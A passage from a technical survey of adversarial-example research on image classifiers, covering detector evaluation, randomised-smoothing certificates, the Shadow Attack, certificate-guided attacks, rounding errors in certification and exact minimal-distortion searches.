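| Orthogonal attack success, before | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| Orthogonal attack success, after | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The values of 0.00 before RADAR are far below chance, and mean that practically every adversarial image looked less suspicious to the detector than every genuine one. The attack had over-optimised against the detector, so a defender could have caught all of these images by rejecting any that looked too harmless. Such a rule would be the counterpart of the logit ceiling, and an attacker could evade it just as easily. Carlini and Wagner's kernel density attack already stopped once an image reached the density of a typical training image.

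After RADAR, the detectors also recognised selective attacks, which they had not trained on, and attacks on classifiers other than their own. But the selective method is closely related to the orthogonal one, and two other results suggest that the attacks in this test were too weak.

Lapid and colleagues found that the attacks generally became less successful as the perturbation budget grew. Orthogonal attacks succeeded up to 17% of the time at some smaller budgets. Any image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the budget increases. The near-zero success rates at 16/255 must therefore understate what an attacker could do in at least some cases, since a smaller change would have worked better.

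The second concerns the attacker's loss, which fell to zero within a few steps before RADAR but levelled off at a much higher value after it. Lapid and colleagues read this as a sign of robustness. A plateau can also mean that the optimiser is stuck, as it was against defensive distillation.

### What a robust detector would imply

There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about such results. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can build a classifier about as robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

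The idea needs little more than the triangle inequality. Suppose that a classifier and its detector accept a genuine image $x$ with the correct label, and that they reject or correctly label everything within $\epsilon$ of it. An attacker changes $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ and hands over the result, $\hat{x}$. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is in range.
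2. Return the label of that image.

Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$. The detector accepted it, so its label must be correct.

Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search an astronomical number of images. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector in a setting where no practical classifier is equally robust. Tramèr offers the proof as a plausibility check. If a paper's detection results imply a classifier far more robust than any that anyone has trained, the evaluation probably missed an attack. He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied robustness far beyond the state of the art.

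The same check applies to RADAR. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers was correct on 94.2% of clean images, and the attack success rate against its detector rounded to zero at 16/255. Even if the detector wrongly rejects 5% of genuine images, the construction gives a classifier with about 89% robust accuracy at half that budget, 8/255. The best model in the RobustBench ranking at about that time reached 71% at 8/255. Either RADAR had achieved far more than years of work on robust classifiers, or a stronger adaptive attack would find many adversarial images that its detectors accept.

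## What over-optimised inputs do to robustness certificates

Results like RADAR's hold only until someone finds a better attack. A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it covers every possible change within its radius. If a classifier labels an image "cat" with a certified L2 radius of 1, it also assigns the label "cat" to every image within an L2 distance of 1 from the original.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines robustness at a point $x$ as $f(\tilde{x}) = f(x)$ for every allowed modification $\tilde{x}$ of $x$. This definition compares the classifier's answers with each other and not with the correct label, so a certificate for the label "cat" can be valid even if the picture isn't of a cat.

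A classifier can certify a wrong label. Researchers account for this when they test on labelled images by reporting certified accuracy at radius $r$, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least $r$. A user with a new image sees only the predicted label and its radius, and doesn't know the correct label. An attacker can exploit this by over-optimising the image.

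### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$ whose robustness can be certified. To label an image, $g$ runs $f$ on many copies of it, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common label. Earlier researchers had proposed the technique with looser guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

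If $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the label of $g$ is constant within the L2 radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. It is 0 at $p = 0.5$, 2.33 at 0.99 and −2.33 at 0.01.

Two adversarial images can both be misclassified at $\sigma = 0.5$ yet have very different certified radii. One lies on the boundary of the smoothed classifier, where the wrong label and the correct one each get half of the noisy copies, so its radius is $0.25 \times (0 - 0) = 0$. The other lies deep inside the wrong class's region, with $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, so its wrong label is certified within a radius of $0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16$.

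The proof asks how quickly the leading label could lose its majority as the image changes. With two classes, Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. A change of length $d$ then lowers the leading label's probability to at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the second image, a change of 0.5 could lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.91, and a change of 1.16 could lower it to 0.5. No larger radius can be certified from the two probabilities alone, because the worst-case classifier has the same probabilities and changes its label just beyond $R$.

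Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. The standard procedure takes the most common label among 100 noisy copies, then runs 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. At $\sigma = 0.5$, if 99,000 of those copies get that label, the procedure certifies a radius of about 1.15, slightly below the 1.16 it would certify if $p_A$ were known to be 0.99. If all 100,000 agree, the radius is about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9, which is the largest the procedure can return, even for a classifier that gives every image the same label.

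A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the program will answer. Near the edge of the certified region, the leading label may have just over half the votes. Everyday predictions use fewer noisy copies than certification does, too few to establish which label leads when the vote is that close, so the program abstains. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this to make the program abstain often without leaving the certified radius.

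More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, using $\sigma = 0.25$. At a radius of 3, the best result was 12%, using $\sigma = 1$. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% between those two settings. Some of the misclassified images probably received certificates for their wrong labels, even though nobody had attacked them.

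### How much distortion a false certificate needs

An attacker can't get a large radius for free. Suppose the classifier certifies the original image $x$ for the correct label within $R$, and the adversarial image $x'$ for a wrong label within $R'$. If the two images were less than $R + R'$ apart, some point on the line between them would lie inside both certified regions. The classifier would have to give that point two different labels, which is impossible. The attacker's change must therefore satisfy

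$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge R + R'$$

This argument works for any norm, as long as both certificates are true and apply to the same classifier. With randomised smoothing, each certificate can fail 0.1% of the time, so both hold in at least 99.8% of cases.

If the original image has a certified radius $R$ of 0.5, an attacker must change it by at least 1.66 to give the wrong label a certified radius of 1.16. If the classifier abstains on the original image, $R$ is zero and the minimum change is 1.16.

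The linear example shows that this minimum can be exact. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its labels unchanged, and that the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. The table uses $\sigma = 0.5$ and ignores sampling error.

| Image | Distortion | Noisy copies with the predicted label | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 84.1% | 0.5 |
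| $\kappa = 0$ | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| $\kappa = 10$ | 1.0 | 84.1% | 0.5 |
| $\kappa = 20$ | 1.5 | 97.7% | 1.0 |
| $\kappa = 40$ | 2.5 | 99.997% | 2.0 |

In every adversarial row, the distortion is 0.5 plus the radius. At $\kappa = 10$, the wrong label has the same certified radius as the correct label had. At $\kappa = 40$, the true radius is larger than 1.9, the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify.

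This distortion can be harder to see in a larger image. Spread evenly, a change of 1.66 alters each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by about 7.6 grey levels, but each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph by only about 1.1. An attacker may need a much larger change, because this minimum doesn't necessarily fool a smoothed classifier. But the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the change will be visible.

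### The Shadow Attack

The Shadow Attack gives wrong labels large certificates by making changes that are large in norm but hard to notice. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, dropped the usual limit on the norm. They replaced it with three penalties on how the change looks. Written as a minimisation for a wrong class $t$, the objective is

$$\min_\delta\ L_t(x+\delta) + \lambda_c\, C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) + \lambda_s\, Dissim(\delta)$$

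The weights $\lambda$ set the strength of each penalty:

- $C(\delta)$ penalises the average size of the change in each colour channel.
- $TV(\delta)$, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of $\delta$, so the change looks like a soft shadow instead of grain.
- $Dissim(\delta)$ penalises differences between the changes to red, green and blue, so that pixels get lighter or darker without changing colour.

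The penalty on average size is needed because total variation ignores a constant shift. Brightening a whole ImageNet photograph by 20 grey levels is a perturbation with an L2 distortion of about 30 but a total variation of zero.

Against randomised smoothing, $L_t$ is the cross-entropy for the wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the image. Minimising it gives as many of these copies as possible the wrong label, which increases the certified radius. The objective has no floor like the one $\kappa$ sets, so the attack keeps lowering $L_t$ until the penalties outweigh the gain.

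Ghiasi and colleagues ran 300 steps for each target class and kept the best result. They tried every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only ten classes on ImageNet, to save time. The full attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier didn't abstain. A simpler version, which applies the same change to all three colours, succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares average certified radii, with standard deviations in brackets.

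| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Shadow Attack images | Genuine images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.22 (0.005) | 0.14 (0.056) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.35 (0.062) | 0.30 (0.111) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.65 (0.14) | 0.47 (0.234) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.85 (0.442) | 0.78 (0.556) |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.31 (0.109) | 0.30 (0.109) |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.38 (0.191) | 0.61 (0.217) |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.64 (0.322) | 1.04 (0.519) |

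On CIFAR-10, the misclassified attack images had larger certified radii on average than the genuine images. Ghiasi and colleagues claim the same for all their settings, but their ImageNet figures contradict this at the two higher noise levels. One reason may be that the attack had few target classes to choose from. Even at those noise levels, a defender couldn't reject most of the attack images by their radius without also rejecting many genuine ones, because the two ranges overlap.

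The tiny spread at $\sigma = 0.12$ suggests that nearly all of those attack images reached the largest radius the test could certify. With 100,000 noisy copies, that limit would be about 0.46, not 0.22, so the certificates were probably based on only a few hundred copies. A test with more copies might have separated the two groups better or worse.

Training the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples raised the average certified radius of genuine CIFAR-10 images to 0.60 at $\sigma = 0.5$, but the Shadow Attack images still had a larger average radius of 0.65.

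The attack also worked against CROWN-IBP, which certifies images in the L-infinity norm without adding noise. CROWN-IBP computes the range that every value in the network could take if each pixel changed by up to $\epsilon$, and issues a certificate if no combination of values within those ranges could change the label. Ghiasi and colleagues replaced $L_t$ with the part of CROWN-IBP's training loss that rewards narrow ranges, so the attack directly optimised the certificate. The table gives averages over published CIFAR-10 models.

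| $\epsilon$ and models | Genuine images with the correct label and a certificate | Attack images with a wrong label and a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, nine small models | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255, eight large models | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255, nine small models | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255, eight large models | 28.8% | 32.7% |

Replacing the attack's loss with ordinary cross-entropy raised its failure rate by about 50%. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, where the attack failed on about two-thirds of images with its original loss, such an increase would leave almost no certified wrong labels.

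### Outside the certified threat model

Defenders of certification can reply that the Shadow Attack doesn't break any certificate. The guarantee for the original image covers changes smaller than $R$, and the attack uses larger ones. The guarantee for the attack image is also true, since nearby images get the same wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues agree that the certificates are technically correct.

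The reply is sound for certified accuracy. If a classifier certifies 49% of test images correctly at a radius of 0.5, no attacker limited to that radius can reduce its accuracy on those images, and the Shadow Attack doesn't change this figure. However, a user who receives an unknown image can't tell whether someone has already moved it by more than the certified radius, so a large radius is no evidence that the label is correct.

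The L2 limit is also only a proxy for what people notice. A photograph with slightly different lighting can be far outside the limit and still look the same, so a defence that fails on such an image has a practical weakness even if its mathematics is right. *Position* (2025) makes this distinction in its subtitle, "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

Certificates that take less computation may add another way to get a misleading radius. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by randomised smoothing takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It therefore trains a second network to predict how each image's noisy copies would be classified, and uses a separate set of images to calibrate the predicted radii. Statistical guarantees of this kind normally assume that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker can violate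 that assumption by choosing images for which the second network predicts too large a radius.

### Certified detection

A certified detector must reject every successful adversarial example within a stated budget, no matter which attack produced it. It may also reject genuine images, so a detector that rejects everything satisfies the definition. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) therefore reports false alarms as well as detections. It also reports the share of in-budget adversarial examples that the detector both rejects and formally certifies.

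A defender can turn any certified classifier into a certified detector by rejecting every image with a certified radius of $\epsilon$ or less. Suppose an attacker moves a correctly labelled image by at most $\epsilon$ and changes the label the classifier gives it. The original image is then within $\epsilon$ of the adversarial one and has a different label, so the adversarial image can't have a certified radius above $\epsilon$, and the detector rejects it.

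The drawback is that the detector also rejects some genuine images. The smoothed ImageNet classifier has a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, so a detector with $\epsilon = 0.5$ would accept and correctly label only about half of the genuine images. It would reject the rest or accept them with a wrong label.

An over-optimised image can still pass the detector because it lies outside the budget. If the detector accepts the original image and a wrongly labelled version of it, both have radii above $\epsilon$. The two images must then be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, but the guarantee covers changes only up to $\epsilon$. In the linear example with $\epsilon = 0.4$, the detector rejects adversarial images made with $\kappa$ up to 8 and accepts those with a higher $\kappa$. The smallest change that gets past it is just over 0.9.

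The Lipschitz-margin method in the 2026 paper estimates the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the classifier's outputs can change near an image. Dividing the margin by such a limit gives a distance within which the label can't change. A high-confidence adversarial example has a large margin, so this ratio can be large even when the label is wrong. The defender could cap the margin, but an attacker could aim for a margin below the cap, as with the logit ceiling.

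### Attacks that use the certificate

An attacker can also use a certificate to learn how far to move. If the label is constant within $R$, any search inside that region is wasted. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack based on this idea. The attack is designed to find a small change, the opposite of the Shadow Attack's result.

The attack has two stages:

1. While the image has its original label, move it in the direction that most reduces the lead of the top class. Make each step long enough to leave every region already certified for the original label.
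2. Once the label is wrong, move back towards the original image. Keep each step inside the region certified for the wrong label, so that the image remains adversarial.

In the linear example, the original image has a certified radius of 0.5. A step 5% longer than that, 0.525, crosses the boundary and gives an image with a margin of 0.5 and a certified radius of 0.025. Moving back by 95% of this new radius reduces the total change to 0.50125 and the margin to 0.025. After these two steps, the total change is within 0.3% of the shortest possible. Real networks usually need more steps because their certificates underestimate the distance to the boundary.

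The second stage moves the input back towards the boundary, as Tramèr and colleagues did against a detector, but more safely. They tested points along the line, whereas this attack guarantees in advance that its next point will still have the wrong label.

Cullen and colleagues required every adversarial image to have a certified radius above zero, since a radius of zero would probably make a defender suspicious. On smoothed classifiers, the attack's median distortion was on average 11% smaller than the next best attack's on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on ImageNet. The table gives the median distortion at $\sigma = 0.5$, with success rates in brackets.

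| Dataset | Certificate-guided | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.02 (90%) | 2.17 (91%) | 5.46 (93%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83 (91%) | 0.92 (92%) | 3.13 (98%) |
| ImageNet | 1.14 (63%) | 2.05 (82%) | 33.22 (53%) |

The ImageNet comparison is less favourable to the new attack than it looks, because the medians include only successful attacks. The new attack failed much more often than PGD, so it may have missed the harder images. When Cullen and colleagues compared distortions with each image's certified radius, the new attack still did better, exceeding the radius by 127% compared with 211% for PGD. It was also about 11 times faster.

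Its lead over the Carlini-Wagner attack probably reflects poor settings for the older attack. An attack designed to minimise distortion shouldn't produce a median distortion of 33 on ImageNet when DeepFool, which stops at its first success, produced 2.89 in the same test.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret. They would publish only the label, because anyone who knows $\sigma$ and the class probabilities can calculate the radius even if it is hidden. The attack still did better than competing attacks when the attacker had to estimate $\sigma$. Secrecy also doesn't protect against an attacker with full access to the model, who can compute the certificates.

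### When rounding makes a certificate false

Unlike the attacks above, rounding errors can make a certificate false, meaning that the label changes inside the certified radius. The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for cases where the computed radius is slightly larger than the true one. For a linear classifier, the exact radius is the distance to the boundary. If a computer rounds it up, a point between the two radii can have a different label.

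The gap may appear only in the 13th decimal place, and ordinary PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks don't search that finely. Jin and colleagues found the direction of the shortest path to the boundary, moved almost exactly the computed radius along it, and then tested thousands of neighbouring floating-point numbers.

Rounding also affects the measured length of the attacker's change, so an attack may appear to stay within the radius only because the computer underestimates that length. Jin and colleagues therefore used two tests. The lenient one measured the length with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the strict one used an upper bound on the true length.

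On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the success rate levelled off at about 50% in the lenient test and 5% in the strict one. For 45 linear classifiers that each separated two MNIST digits, it reached 23.24% in the lenient test but at most 0.16% in the strict one. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from measuring the change rather than from a wrong radius.

They tested neural networks only with the lenient test:

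- A verifier called β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a very small network with one hidden unit.
- A solver for mixed-integer programs wrongly certified 15.8% of images for an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units. For a network with all hidden weights forced to be positive, the rate was 60.8%.
- Against randomised smoothing on MNIST, the attack succeeded up to 21.11% of the time, although the certificates had a stated failure rate of 0.1%.

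Many of these failures would matter little for image files, because neighbouring floating-point numbers differ by much less than a grey level and saving the image would often erase the difference. But the failures still show that the programs didn't provide the guarantee their proofs described.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't reliably fix the problem. The error grows with the number of inputs and operations, and Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that failed even after they subtracted 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks lower and upper limits through every calculation and returns the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

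Rounding can also produce counterexamples well inside the certified region. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrated this with a base classifier for a single pixel value. It subtracts $a = 210/255$ from its input, adds $a$ again, and outputs class 1 if the result equals the input:

$$F(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } (x - a) + a = x, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

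This is always true with exact numbers, but in floating-point arithmetic it was true for practically every noisy copy of a pixel with value $a$ and only 46% of the noisy copies of a black pixel. Adding the noise leaves a rounding pattern that reveals the pixel's original value. Randomised smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ therefore labelled the pixel at $a$ as class 1 and certified a radius of 1.26, even though the black pixel was only 0.82 away and had the other label.

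The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that labels CIFAR-10 images as one of two groups of classes, and it had 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images. Yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a robustness test on known images, much as some carmakers programmed vehicles to recognise emissions tests.

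Unlike the failures Jin and colleagues found, these don't depend on changes too small to store in an image file. But they require a classifier built to exploit rounding, and the researchers found no substantial difference in the ordinary models they tested.

The repair rounds every noisy pixel to a whole grey level before the network receives it. It draws these rounded values directly with integer random numbers, which avoids uncontrolled errors in the noise. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius fell to 0.6, which was too small to include the black pixel. For an ordinary ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. When the program reused the same noise for all images, certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82.

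### Bounds from both sides

A certificate puts a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, provided its arithmetic is sound. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the nearest adversarial example can be no farther away than the one the attack found. If a certificate covers a radius of 1 and an attack succeeds at a distance of 1.5, the true distance is between 1 and 1.5.

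This makes minimum-norm attacks useful for testing certificates. High-confidence examples are much less useful, because a change chosen for its large margin gives little information about the nearest boundary. In the linear example, an attack with $\kappa = 40$ gives an upper bound of 2.5 when the true distance is 0.5.

The gap is still wide for smoothed classifiers. In the tests by Cullen and colleagues, the certificate-guided attack typically found adversarial examples 56% beyond the certified radius on CIFAR-10, 82% to 90% beyond it on MNIST, and 127% to 157% beyond it on ImageNet. The certified radii are too small, the attacks miss closer adversarial examples, or both, and these figures can't show how much each contributes.

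*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to improve the lower bound using a limit on how fast the base classifier's outputs can change. The radius of Cohen and colleagues is already the best possible given only the probabilities under noise, so improving it requires more information about the classifier, such as this limit.

### How close the Carlini-Wagner attack comes to the optimum

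For a small enough network, a program can find the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a program that proves properties of networks with ReLU units. Given an image, a target label and a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists.

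Carlini and colleagues started from an adversarial example made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, using its distance from the original input as the first upper bound and zero as the first lower bound. They repeatedly tested a distance between the two bounds and narrowed the range until it was below 0.001. The distance of the last adversarial example they found was therefore within 0.001 of the smallest possible.

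The network classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy but had only 72 hidden units. The tests used ten images with nine target labels each, first on the ordinary network and then on a version trained on adversarial examples. Many searches ran out of time, and the table covers only those that finished.

| Network and norm | Finished searches | Carlini-Wagner distance | Smallest distance | Average improvement |
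|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack came within about 12% of the optimum on average. They disregarded the ordinary network's L1 results because only six searches had finished. In many individual cases, however, the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack had found. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, this gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target label.

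Gradient descent had usually started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. A small initial step towards the proven optimum was enough for it to get there. Random starting steps, which Carlini and Wagner had recommended in their original paper, helped little. An attacker doesn't know the right direction in advance, so running the same attack for longer wouldn't necessarily find the optimum.

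The experiment also tested a defence, adversarial training, without relying on the quality of an attack. On the 35 cases that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest L-infinity distance from 0.039 to 0.165. But in seven of those cases, the trained network was less robust than the ordinary one, by 12.8% on average.

These results are the best available measurement of how far the Carlini-Wagner attack is from optimal, but they cover a narrow case. The experiment did not include the L2 norm, for which Carlini and Wagner designed their main attack. The searches that finished may also have been the easier ones, and larger networks could have more local minima.

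The solver is too slow for large networks, although *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) mentions faster successors. That year, Cohen and colleagues reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.
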